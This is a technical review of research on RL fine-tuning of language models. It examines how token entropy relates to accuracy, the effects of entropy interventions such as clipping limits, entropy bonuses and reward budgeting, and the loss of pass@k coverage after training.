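By definition, accuracy can reach its maximum before entropy reaches zero. In the three-answer example from the first section, removing the wrong answer C raises accuracy to 1 and leaves 0.66 nats of entropy. Collapsing onto A then removes the remaining entropy without improving accuracy. The formula assumes that accuracy reaches its ceiling at zero entropy, but only measurements can show whether these models behave that way in training.

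### Forecasts from the first 36 steps

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps and used them to predict accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error was 0.9 points in maths and 1.2 points in code. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 points in code.

These errors are small, and the fit didn't use the data on which they were measured. But the formula doesn't include time, so predicting the accuracy at step 150 requires the entropy at step 150, which is unknown at step 36. Early in a run, a developer can calculate only the accuracy ceiling, and must assume that entropy will keep falling to about zero.

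The errors should also be compared with the gain still to come at step 36, which was about 15% of the way through these runs. On the average timeline of the 11 models, between 76% and 93% of the gain has happened by that point. If a run gained 20 points in total, 1.4 to 4.8 points would remain, and a forecast of no further change would miss the final accuracy by that amount. The error of 0.5 points in maths is clearly better than that, but the error of 1.9 points in code may be little better than predicting no change.

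### What the coefficients depend on

Cui and colleagues tested whether the algorithm matters by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, RLOO and PRIME. RLOO compares each answer with the average reward of the others in its group, and PRIME adds learned scores for the steps within an answer. All three produced the same curve, so the researchers infer that a and b depend on the model and its training data. Training the same model on a different dataset did change the coefficients. The formula also fitted models that had learned to follow instructions before the runs began.

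The evidence on algorithms comes from one model, and the three methods differ mainly in how they calculate an answer's advantage (how much better it did than expected). A method designed to preserve entropy would probably change the curve more than these three do.

Across the five sizes of Qwen2.5 in the study, both coefficients varied linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their best-of-n coefficients. A developer could in principle train the small models in a family and extend the two lines to predict a larger model's ceiling without training it. However, Cui and colleagues fitted the lines to models they had already trained. Predicting the 32-billion-parameter model from the four smaller ones would be a harder test. The models also share an architecture and a similar training history, so the lines may not apply outside the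 family.

### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, z, and the token's probability p is proportional to exp(z). A training step changes the logits by small amounts Δz, and the effect on entropy follows in three steps.

1. Each probability changes by p × (Δz − the average Δz), where the average weights each token by its probability. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average.
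2. For small changes, the entropy changes by −Σ log p × Δp. (Differentiating −Σ p log p also gives a term −Σ Δp, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one.)
3. Putting the first expression into the second gives ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).

The covariance is positive when already likely tokens get the largest logit increases, and entropy then falls. If unlikely tokens get the largest increases, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

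Δz depends on the training algorithm. In the basic policy gradient method, Δz is the learning rate times p times the token's advantage A. In a variant called the natural policy gradient, it is the learning rate times A. In both cases, rewarding a likely token lowers entropy.

How likely the token must be is the subject of a sharper result by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They raise the logit of a single token by a small amount ε and leave the others alone. The three steps above then give

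ΔH ≈ −ε·p·(H + log p)

The bracketed term is negative when log p is below −H. Rewarding a token therefore raises entropy only if its probability is below exp(−H), and penalising a token has the opposite effect.

For example, suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.80 nats, so the threshold is exp(−0.80), or 0.45. The second column of the table gives the change in entropy when the token's logit rises by 0.1.

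| Probability of the token | Change when only its logit rises | Change in a GRPO-style step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.031 | −0.014 |
| 0.2 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| 0.1 | +0.015 | +0.032 |

In a real update, when GRPO rewards a sampled token, it raises that token's logit and also lowers every candidate's logit in proportion to its probability. Wang and colleagues show that the simple threshold then no longer holds. Instead, each candidate has a score p(H + log p), and rewarding a token lowers entropy if its score is above the probability-weighted average score. The last column of the table shows the result for an update of the same size. In this example, the threshold rises from 0.45 to about 0.60, so rewarding a moderately likely token can still raise entropy.

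If the model samples the three tokens at their own probabilities and every sample gets the same reward, the last column gives an expected entropy change of 0.7 × (−0.014) + 0.2 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.032, which is zero apart from rounding. Wang and colleagues prove this in general. To a first approximation, then, entropy falls because likely tokens tend to earn higher rewards than unlikely ones, not just because the model samples them more often. If the token with probability 0.7 is right and the other two are wrong, GRPO rewards the first and penalises the others, and both updates reduce entropy. If the likely token is wrong and the other two are right, both updates increase it.

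Trained models are usually in the first situation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, tracked a 4-billion-parameter model during training and found that it consistently gave higher probability to its above-average answers than to its below-average ones. This would explain why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero within each group. Cui and colleagues found a larger covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones. This fits the same explanation, because a model's confidence is a better guide to the right answer on easy problems.

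### How well the mechanism matches real training

Cui and colleagues checked their result on Qwen2.5-7B by treating a whole answer as a single choice. The covariance was large at the start, when entropy was falling fast, and settled at a lower positive value as the fall slowed. Over the run, the covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed very similar curves.

The match is much worse for individual tokens. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate with measured changes in token entropy during GRPO training of three models, and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.05. Their own estimator, which also accounts for GRPO's limits on each update, reached correlations between 0.39 and 0.42. They attribute the gap to the covariance estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch.

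Both findings can be true, because an average over thousands of answers can follow the general trend even when the estimate is nearly useless for any single token. The earlier study also compares two series that start high and settle down, a pattern that is fairly easy to match.

The net effect on entropy is small because large opposing effects nearly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average contribution per token to the covariance was 0.003. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, which added 0.076 to the overall average, so the other half must have subtracted about 0.073. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, nearly 2,000 times the overall mean. Altering the updates for very few tokens can therefore change how entropy develops, and Cui and colleagues went on to make use of this.

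Wang and colleagues tested their score more directly by choosing which tokens the model could learn from. In correct answers, entropy fell when they kept only the updates for tokens with positive scores, and rose when they kept only those for tokens with negative scores. In wrong answers the pattern reversed, as the theory predicts.

The covariance does not cover every case. Random rewards can't favour likely answers, so entropy should stay constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that it changes anyway, and traces this to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Cui and colleagues' derivation also treats every logit as an independent parameter, whereas in a neural network an update to one token affects others. Li and colleagues drop that assumption and reach the similar conclusion that rewarding an answer lowers entropy if the model was already sufficiently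 confident in it.

### From the mechanism to the exponential

An explanation of why entropy falls doesn't explain why accuracy should follow an exponential curve. For that, one also needs to know how much accuracy each step adds. Take a single prompt under the natural policy gradient. A step raises the expected reward by the learning rate times the variance of the advantage, and lowers entropy by the learning rate times Cov(log p, A). The accuracy gained per nat of entropy lost is therefore

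Var(A) / Cov(log p, A)

The formula requires this ratio to equal a·exp(H) at every moment of training. The covariance argument gives no reason why it should.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives an exponential from further assumptions. In its model, training changes the probabilities of solution strategies that many prompts share. Each strategy has an average success rate f, the best rate is b, and all strategies start equally likely. After training time τ, each strategy's probability is proportional to exp(τf). Liu also assumes that the number of strategies within a small gap g of the best one grows like g^κ, where κ describes how densely strategies cluster near the best one.

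As training goes on, only strategies within a gap of roughly 1/τ of the best keep much probability. The average shortfall in accuracy, b − R, is then about κ/τ. The effective number of surviving strategies shrinks like 1/τ^κ, so their entropy is a constant minus κ·log τ. Eliminating τ from these two relations gives

b − R = a·exp(H/κ)

With κ = 1, this is Cui and colleagues' formula. With κ = 2, accuracy would change less steeply with entropy. In simulations with κ set to 0.5, 1 and 2, the logarithm of the shortfall rose with entropy at slopes of 2.006, 0.986 and 0.487, close to the predicted 2, 1 and 0.5.

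The derivation makes the exponential more plausible but supports the ceiling much less, because it applies only to a middle stretch of training, while many good strategies are still in use. At zero entropy only one strategy is left, and if it is the best one, accuracy in Liu's model is b rather than b − a. Liu credits a concurrent paper with proving that the final stretch, where Cui and colleagues' formula puts the ceiling, is not exponential.

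Also, Liu's H is the entropy of strategies, not tokens, and the two can move in opposite directions. In one of Liu's constructed examples, strategy entropy falls from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27. Cui and colleagues measured token entropy, so the derivation applies to their data only if the two kinds of entropy moved together.

### A fit by hand

Two invented checkpoints are enough to fit the formula. Suppose that a model has an accuracy of 0.30 when its entropy is 0.6 nats, and 0.42 when its entropy is 0.3. The values of exp(H) are 1.822 and 1.350. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

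0.42 − 0.30 = a × (1.822 − 1.350)

This gives a = 0.12 / 0.472, or about 0.25. Then b = 0.30 + 0.254 × 1.822, or about 0.76, and the ceiling b − a is 0.51.

A straight line through the same checkpoints starts at an accuracy of 0.54 at zero entropy and falls by 0.4 for each nat of entropy. The table compares the two.

| Token entropy | Exponential | Straight line | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
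| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.482 | 0.500 | 1.8 |
| 0.00 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 3.1 |

The choice of curve moves the ceiling by 3 points, but between the two checkpoints the curves never differ by more than half a point. A third checkpoint between them would not show which curve was right, because on a test of 500 problems with one attempt each, an accuracy of 36% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gap would require more than 11,000 problems.

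More data from late in training would help to locate the ceiling but would hardly help to identify the formula. For small H, exp(H) is approximately 1 + H, so the curve is almost a straight line with slope −a. Below 0.1 nats, the exponential in this example stays within 0.04 points of a straight line. Cui and colleagues fitted some of their two-coefficient curves to over 200 checkpoints, but they tested the models at regular intervals, and on average 94% of the entropy loss occurred in the first third of 2,400 steps. In a run of that length, about two thirds of the checkpoints would fall in the last 6% of the entropy range. The evidence for the exponential shape therefore has to come from the relatively few checkpoints at the beginning.

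The same difficulty appears when researchers plot accuracy against computing power instead of entropy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two formulas to reinforcement learning runs, one that levels off and one that keeps rising, and finds them often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When training continued, one model followed the rising curve more closely and another levelled off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a power law fitted to most of a long run predicted a final accuracy of 100%, but accuracy levelled off near 65%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that even with a suitable formula, researchers can't reliably identify a ceiling unless the runs are long enough to approach it.

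### Two quantities that both change with time

A good fit may also arise when neither quantity affects the other. Suppose that each depends only on the number of training steps. Entropy starts at 0.6 nats and decays towards zero with a time constant of 125 steps, so 37% of it is left after 125 steps. Accuracy starts at 0.30 and approaches 0.50 with a time constant of 100 steps.

The curve R = 0.743 − 0.243·exp(H) matches these two unconnected processes to within half a point throughout. When fitted only to the starting point and step 36, the formula predicts a ceiling of 0.496, close to the true final accuracy of 0.50.

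These time constants happen to suit the formula. If both were 100 steps, the ceiling forecast from step 36 would be 3.6 points too low. The good fits across many models are therefore somewhat informative, because unrelated processes would have to keep a similar ratio of speeds in run after run. But a shared cause could produce that ratio. For example, larger updates would speed up both the rise in accuracy and the fall in entropy.

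Accuracy can also change the average entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that overall entropy doesn't reliably rank models by how well they reason, partly because correct and incorrect answers differ in uncertainty. Suppose wrong answers average 0.8 nats per token and right answers 0.3, and all answers are equally long. When accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, the average falls from 0.65 to 0.55 nats, although neither kind of answer has become more uniform. Part of the measured tradeoff between accuracy and entropy could come from this change in the proportion of right answers.

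*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also objects that when a plateau coincides with a drop in entropy, the drop may not have caused it. Settling this requires experiments that change entropy on purpose.

Cui and colleagues write that "this predictability is not arguably universal", because other groups had seen different entropy patterns with different starting models, or when training on answers that the model had not written itself. They also limit the formula to runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

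## What happens to the entropy curve when entropy is changed on purpose

Experiments that change entropy directly can help show whether a model trades entropy for accuracy, as Cui and colleagues describe it, or whether the two merely change together. A good fit between accuracy and token entropy is consistent with both. If gaining accuracy requires losing entropy, a run whose entropy stays high should remain at the low-accuracy end of the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b. Otherwise, its accuracy can rise above the curve.

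### Holding entropy at its starting level

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports the most direct test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. Their target was the model's entropy before training, which was 0.366 nats on 1,000 of the prompts. Whenever entropy was below the target during training, they added an entropy bonus to the objective and kept strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target.

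Accuracy still rose from 10% to 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 31% for a plain GRPO run whose entropy ended at 0.018 nats. Average accuracy over five maths tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for the plain run.

A rough fit of the formula to the start and end of the plain run gives a = 58 percentage points. The run with the bonus ended at 0.309 nats, where that curve predicts an average accuracy of 25%, 20 points below the accuracy it actually reached.

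The researchers trained 19 variants, using different methods to raise or lower entropy. The table shows seven of them. The untrained model had an average accuracy of 20.4% and a pass@64 of 68.4%.

| Variant | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only from above-average answers | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Larger decreases allowed for penalised tokens | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
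| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Plain GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Larger increases allowed for rewarded tokens | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Learning only from below-average answers | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Entropy differs by a factor of 60 between the first and last rows, but accuracy differs by only 0.4 points. Across all 19 variants, exp(H) accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy, and without the run in the last row the correlation is practically zero. Pass@64 is more sensitive to entropy, since the two runs with the lowest entropy solved slightly fewer problems in 64 tries than the untrained model.

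The results were different for code. These models had trained only on maths, yet their accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, had a rank correlation of −0.89 with entropy. The run with the entropy bonus scored 6.3% and the plain run 12.4%, so holding entropy up does seem to have lowered accuracy on this test. The correlations on the five maths tests were between −0.15 and 0.42. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, the correlation was 0.63, which the researchers group with the weak correlations although it is not weak. Low entropy therefore went with better code, worse instruction-following and no consistent difference in maths, whereas a general tradeoff between reward and entropy should at least have the same sign on every test.

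The researchers also lowered entropy by making the training problems less varied. A model trained on 616 similar problems had lower entropy than one trained on all 17,000 but did about as well.

### Loosening and tightening the clipping limits

Changing GRPO's clipping limits also changes entropy. By default, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops penalising one once its probability has fallen by 20%. Rare tokens reach these limits first, because a small absolute change in their probability is a large relative change. Loosening the upper limit therefore raises entropy by letting rare tokens in good answers gain more probability, while loosening the lower limit reduces entropy by letting rare tokens in bad answers lose more.

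Hao and colleagues varied one limit at a time and measured average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Limit varied | 10% | 20% (default) | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| Lower | 43.7 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 42.0 |

With a loose upper limit, entropy fell early and then kept growing. With a lower limit of 20% or more, it quickly approached zero. The two settings in the last column pushed entropy in opposite directions, and each lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that accuracy suffers when entropy collapses or explodes, and that training works best when entropy stays in a stable range.

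The numbers support this only partly. The default setting has the highest score in both rows, and entropy collapses there too. When Hao and colleagues removed almost all clipping on both sides, plain GRPO again tended towards entropy collapse but scored 44.9, slightly more than with the default limits. The losses in the last column may therefore come from lopsided clipping limits rather than the level of entropy. They are also small compared with the 23 points the model gained from training. The researchers tested the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score from each run, which would hide some of the damage if accuracy fell late in training.

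Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and weakens the updates with the largest effects in either direction. It scored 48.6, while seven other entropy interventions scored between 44.0 and 45.7. One of the seven encourages exploration by giving uncertain tokens a larger advantage. It sped up the collapse once entropy had begun to fall, yet still scored 45.1, almost a point above plain GRPO. Scores appear to depend more on how a method changes entropy than on how much entropy remains.

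Cui and colleagues' own remedies point the same way. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain the updates of the few tokens with the highest covariance, about 0.02% of them, to slow the loss of entropy. Later groups have compared Clip-Cov with a baseline on several models, using different sets of tests:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports 45.0 with and without it, although it raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.209 nats. Hao and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points on the same model.
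- On Qwen2.5-14B, Hao and colleagues found a loss of 1.7 points.
- On Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues found a gain of 1.0 point.
- On Qwen3-8B, *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reports a loss of 4.0 points compared with DAPO, the GRPO variant that it modifies.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

In all these experiments, the model still learns from the reward which answers are right, so entropy is never the only thing that changes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* removes this information from the reward by assigning each answer 0 or 1 at random. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way on a mixed set of maths problems, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

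They explain the rise with a small example. Suppose a model chooses between two options and learns from random rewards without clipping. On average, its entropy falls if the more likely option's probability is below 0.824 and rises if it is above. A language model assigns very high probability to most of the tokens it generates, so random updates can easily raise its entropy.

Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. Without clipping, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark often improved as entropy rose. Another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved with clipping. Without clipping, it also improved at first, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. On harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement, and one run converged to a poor, low-entropy policy. The researchers conclude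 that entropy has no deterministic causal effect on performance.

That conclusion is reasonable, because a single case in which accuracy and entropy rise together refutes the claim that improving accuracy always requires lowering entropy. But turning clipping off also allows larger and less stable updates, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of entropy.

It is also unclear why random rewards help. The researchers argue that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If 8 of 16 answers are right, random rewards divert 4 units of credit from the right answers on average, and if 14 are right, they divert only 1.75. In both cases, though, that is all the credit the right answers would have received from correct rewards. The argument explains why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

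### A temporary boost

If low entropy causes a model to plateau, adding entropy early in training should let it reach a higher plateau. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* tests this with three runs of Qwen3-8B. The first used plain GRPO, the second added 0.01 times the entropy to the training objective, and the third added the same amount to the reward. After 500 steps, the researchers switched off both bonuses and trained all three models the same way for another 500 steps.

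Both bonuses raised entropy, by different amounts. The runs with bonuses were at first less accurate than the baseline run. After the bonuses stopped, entropy and accuracy both moved back towards the baseline, and neither bonus improved final accuracy.

This is the cleanest of the experiments because all three runs end with identical training, so any difference at the end must come from what happened earlier. It rules out a period of high entropy being enough to raise the plateau, but keeping entropy up throughout might still help, since the model had 500 steps to lose whatever it had gained. The test also covers only one model and one bonus strength.

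### More accuracy with less entropy

The same researchers then improved accuracy without protecting entropy. Their method, reward budgeting, splits one unit of reward per prompt equally among the correct answers. If a model gives eight answers, a single correct one gets the whole unit, while seven correct ones get a seventh each.

This weakens the updates on prompts that the model can already solve. Under GRPO, the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is about 3.0 whether one or seven of the eight answers are right. Under reward budgeting, it is 1 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. For right/wrong rewards, the researchers show that this amounts to maximising a function of the success rate p whose slope is

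[1 − (1 − p)⁷] / p

for groups of eight. Each further point of success therefore counts about five times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.9. Ordinary expected reward counts every point equally.

On Qwen3-8B, reward budgeting raised GRPO's average score on five tests from 59.9 to 66.5. It also raised the scores of five other training methods by 3.2 to 4.9 points. In most of these runs, entropy was lower than in the corresponding baseline, so higher entropy can't explain the gains in those runs.

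Three small tests account for 6.0 points of the main gain, an average of 6.7 points. The average weights all tests equally, though their sizes differ greatly. The three tests, AMC23 and two years of AIME, have 100 problems in total, and GRPO's score rose by 10 points on each test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the gain was 1.2 points.

The two kinds of run do not appear to share one curve on which lower entropy brings higher accuracy, because the baselines had already levelled off and the entropy bonuses had not moved the plateau in either direction. The researchers suggest looking at how strongly the objective turns a difference in reward into a difference in probability. With a KL penalty of strength β, this depends on the reward gap between right and wrong answers divided by β. They trained Qwen3-8B with ratios of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. A higher ratio made accuracy level off earlier,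 but the runs with lower ratios ended with lower accuracy. Once they controlled for the ratio, entropy was a much weaker predictor of future accuracy.

They also warn about averaging. When they average 12 runs of a Llama model, accuracy clearly levels off as entropy falls, but the entropy paths of individual training methods differ much more than the average suggests. Cui and colleagues report an average over 11 models, which could hide similar differences, although they also fitted their formula to each run separately.

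### When the entropy is lost

One reason for these mixed results may be that the same change in entropy affects performance by different amounts at different points in training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* divides GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B into a rising stage, when accuracy improves quickly, and a plateau stage, when it improves slowly.

In the rising stage, most of the fall in entropy came from wrong answers, which started with higher entropy and lost it faster. Mixed languages, garbled text and unmarked final answers also disappeared from the model's output during this stage. Removing these faults lowers entropy and raises accuracy without removing any useful alternative.

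In the plateau stage, over 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. Learning was concentrated in a few uncertain tokens, often at points where the reasoning could go more than one way, so losing entropy there is more likely to remove a real alternative.

The researchers also tested giving more weight to answers with high perplexity, meaning those whose tokens the model had given low probabilities. This raised entropy considerably but improved accuracy less than favouring low-perplexity answers did. About 7% of the resulting model's answers had faults such as garbled text, compared with 3% under the opposite weighting, so some of the added entropy was noise.

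If the stages differ in this way, a single coefficient *a* can describe only the average value of entropy over a whole run.

Li and colleagues schedule entropy much as developers schedule the learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range for entropy. The model learns only from its below-average answers when entropy is below the range, which tends to raise entropy, and only from its above-average answers when entropy is above the range. This moves entropy to a chosen value within a few steps, so the researchers could compare whole schedules.

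One experiment compared a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats with two schedules that lowered the target from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The fixed target worked at first but became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. By then the model was giving few wrong answers, so each attempt to raise entropy depended on very little data. Both falling schedules kept improving beyond 400,000 samples, and the linear one did slightly better.

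With Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised GRPO's average on three maths tests from 47.2 to 53.5, while an ordinary entropy bonus gave 47.0. The benefit was smaller with GSPO, a related algorithm that computes its updates over whole answers, where the average rose from 47.4 to 49.8.

In a longer comparison, plain GRPO's score on AIME 2025 fell from 9.9% after 100,000 samples to 9.4% after 400,000, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. Clip-Cov did well on MATH500 until 300,000 samples, then lost 2.2 points when its entropy rose sharply.

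These results are the best evidence for the view that managing entropy can raise the plateau. They don't support keeping entropy as high as possible, because under the best schedule most of it is gone by the end. They also don't isolate the effect of entropy, since Entrocraft works by choosing which answers the model learns from, and that choice could help for other reasons. A useful comparison would be to discard the same numbers of good and bad answers at the same stages without following an entropy target.

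### Training compute as a rival predictor

A developer could also predict accuracy from training compute, the amount of computation that a run uses. Khatri and colleagues do this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study in which a power law wrongly predicted perfect accuracy. They replace the power law with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

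Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises. If B = 1, the run has made 75% of its gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000.

Compute is more practical than entropy for forecasting because a developer knows it in advance. It also keeps increasing whatever happens to entropy. When an intervention holds entropy constant, the exponential formula predicts the same accuracy for the whole run, but a compute curve can still describe the improvement.

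The sigmoid has one more free coefficient than the exponential, and it is no more universal. After the same 400,000 samples, Li and colleagues' four training methods scored between 9.4% and 16.2% on AIME 2025. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* notes that Khatri and colleagues also found different ceilings for different algorithms. A developer who changes the method therefore has to fit the curve again. As with the exponential, an early fit may get the ceiling wrong.

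Compute is a better predictor of a run's final accuracy than entropy. Entropy may still be worth recording, because it can reveal an approaching instability, like the one that hurt Clip-Cov, that a smooth compute curve would not show.

### What the formula can still predict

Most of these experiments fall outside the conditions Cui and colleagues set, which exclude entropy bonuses and KL penalties, so a run that leaves the curve because of an entropy bonus doesn't contradict their formula. The maths results do contradict the broader description of accuracy as something a model gains in exchange for entropy, because the models gained as much accuracy without losing entropy.

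Within those limits, the formula can estimate how much more accuracy a run would gain if its training stayed the same. If a run has reached 49% and the fitted ceiling is 51%, at most 2 points remain, so changing the method is probably a better use of compute than training for more steps. If the run is at 35%, continuing is more attractive. The ceiling is a forecast for one training recipe, and a different recipe may exceed it.

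It is less clear how much a recipe must change to count as a different one. Cui and colleagues infer that the coefficients depend on the model and the data, not on the algorithm. But the two plain GRPO runs in the first table used the same model and data and differed only in the number of updates per batch. The curve through the start and end of the four-update run predicts 38.7% at the final entropy of the one-update run, but that run reached 44.1%. This check is rough because the curve passes through only two points, but it suggests that even a routine training setting can change the coefficients, and that a developer should fit them again after changing such a setting.

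## Single-try accuracy against solution coverage in agents

A developer may care less about a model's token entropy than about which problems the model can still solve. Pass@k measures that directly. In 2025, pass@k comparisons provided the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning raises accuracy but reduces coverage. In 2026, a group led from Meta condensed such comparisons into one number, the sharpening tax, and measured it on agents. Agents are models that act over several turns, for example by searching a shop's website and clicking on products.

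### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-tuned versions on maths, programming and visual problems. The tuned models did better with one try per problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its tuned version.

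A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by guessing, and more tries make a lucky guess more likely. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the crossover on GSM8K.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and, during training, tested it on 821 new competition problems. The last column shows the coverage lost since the previous row divided by the accuracy gained.

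| Training step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Coverage points lost per accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | – |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 0.85 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 2.25 |

Coverage fell by only 0.8 points during the first 15 points of accuracy gain, then by 2.7 points during the last 1.2. The early figure is imprecise because 0.8 points is only about seven problems, but the coverage lost per point of accuracy gained clearly rose during the run. This change was not visible in accuracy on the training problems, which kept climbing from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450.

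Coverage also depended on the algorithm. RLOO and a related method, Reinforce++, both reached about 28% accuracy on the same test with a pass@256 of 69% to 70%, no lower than the base model's. GRPO at step 450 was equally accurate, but its pass@256 was more than 5 points lower than theirs.

Lower entropy accounts for only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a tuned model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast raised the pass@k curve at every k.

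### How lost variety spreads between questions

GRPO gets no learning signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, so it is not obvious why training should make a model worse at questions it has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) studied this by treating a training run as a series of attempts at each question. A run that samples 16 answers per question in each pass over the data makes 160 attempts per question in ten passes. The paper compared the training run with sampling the same number of answers from the base model without training it.

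The training runs solved new questions faster than the base models at first but eventually solved fewer. They also produced fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had not yet solved. The early lead and the later deficit must both come from transfer between questions. If training on one question did not affect the others, the model would treat each unsolved question exactly as the base model does, and both would solve new questions at the same rate. The count of distinct answers is weaker evidence, because the training run and the base model have different questions left to solve.

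Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the transfer mathematically. Suppose that a small training step uses answer y to question x, with advantage A and learning rate η. The log-probability of another answer y′ to another question x′ then changes by approximately

η × A × K

where K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If K is negative, rewarding one right answer makes the other less likely. Easy questions produce most of the right answers and therefore most of the positive updates, so harder questions tend to lose.

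In the maths runs, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Between checkpoints, pass@128 dropped more when the probability of earlier right answers dropped more. This correlation is not very surprising, because both depend on how likely the model is to answer correctly.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) provides more direct evidence by training models on one problem at a time. Relearning one problem raised success on it from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16, but reduced success from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64 on a family of problems the model had already mastered.

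More sampling may not recover what a model loses this way. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems through an RLVR run and found 33 that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275. At step 275, up to 2,048 attempts per problem recovered none of them, while 64 attempts recovered all 33 comparison problems. A coverage score for the range of solution types among correct answers rose from 0.178 in the base model to a peak of 0.538 early in training, then fell to 0.253 by the end. Comparing only the base model with the final checkpoint would suggest that training had slightly increased variety.

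### Training that extends coverage

The crossover is not inevitable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses teacher guidance on a few problems that the model almost never solves, so that some attempts succeed and can be reinforced. This improved pass@256 more consistently than standard RLVR did.

Agents may also differ from maths models because they can gather information as they go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the untrained agent scored 36.3% with one try and the agent trained with GRPO scored 33.5%. With 64 tries, the trained agent led by 81% to 77%, the reverse of the usual crossover.

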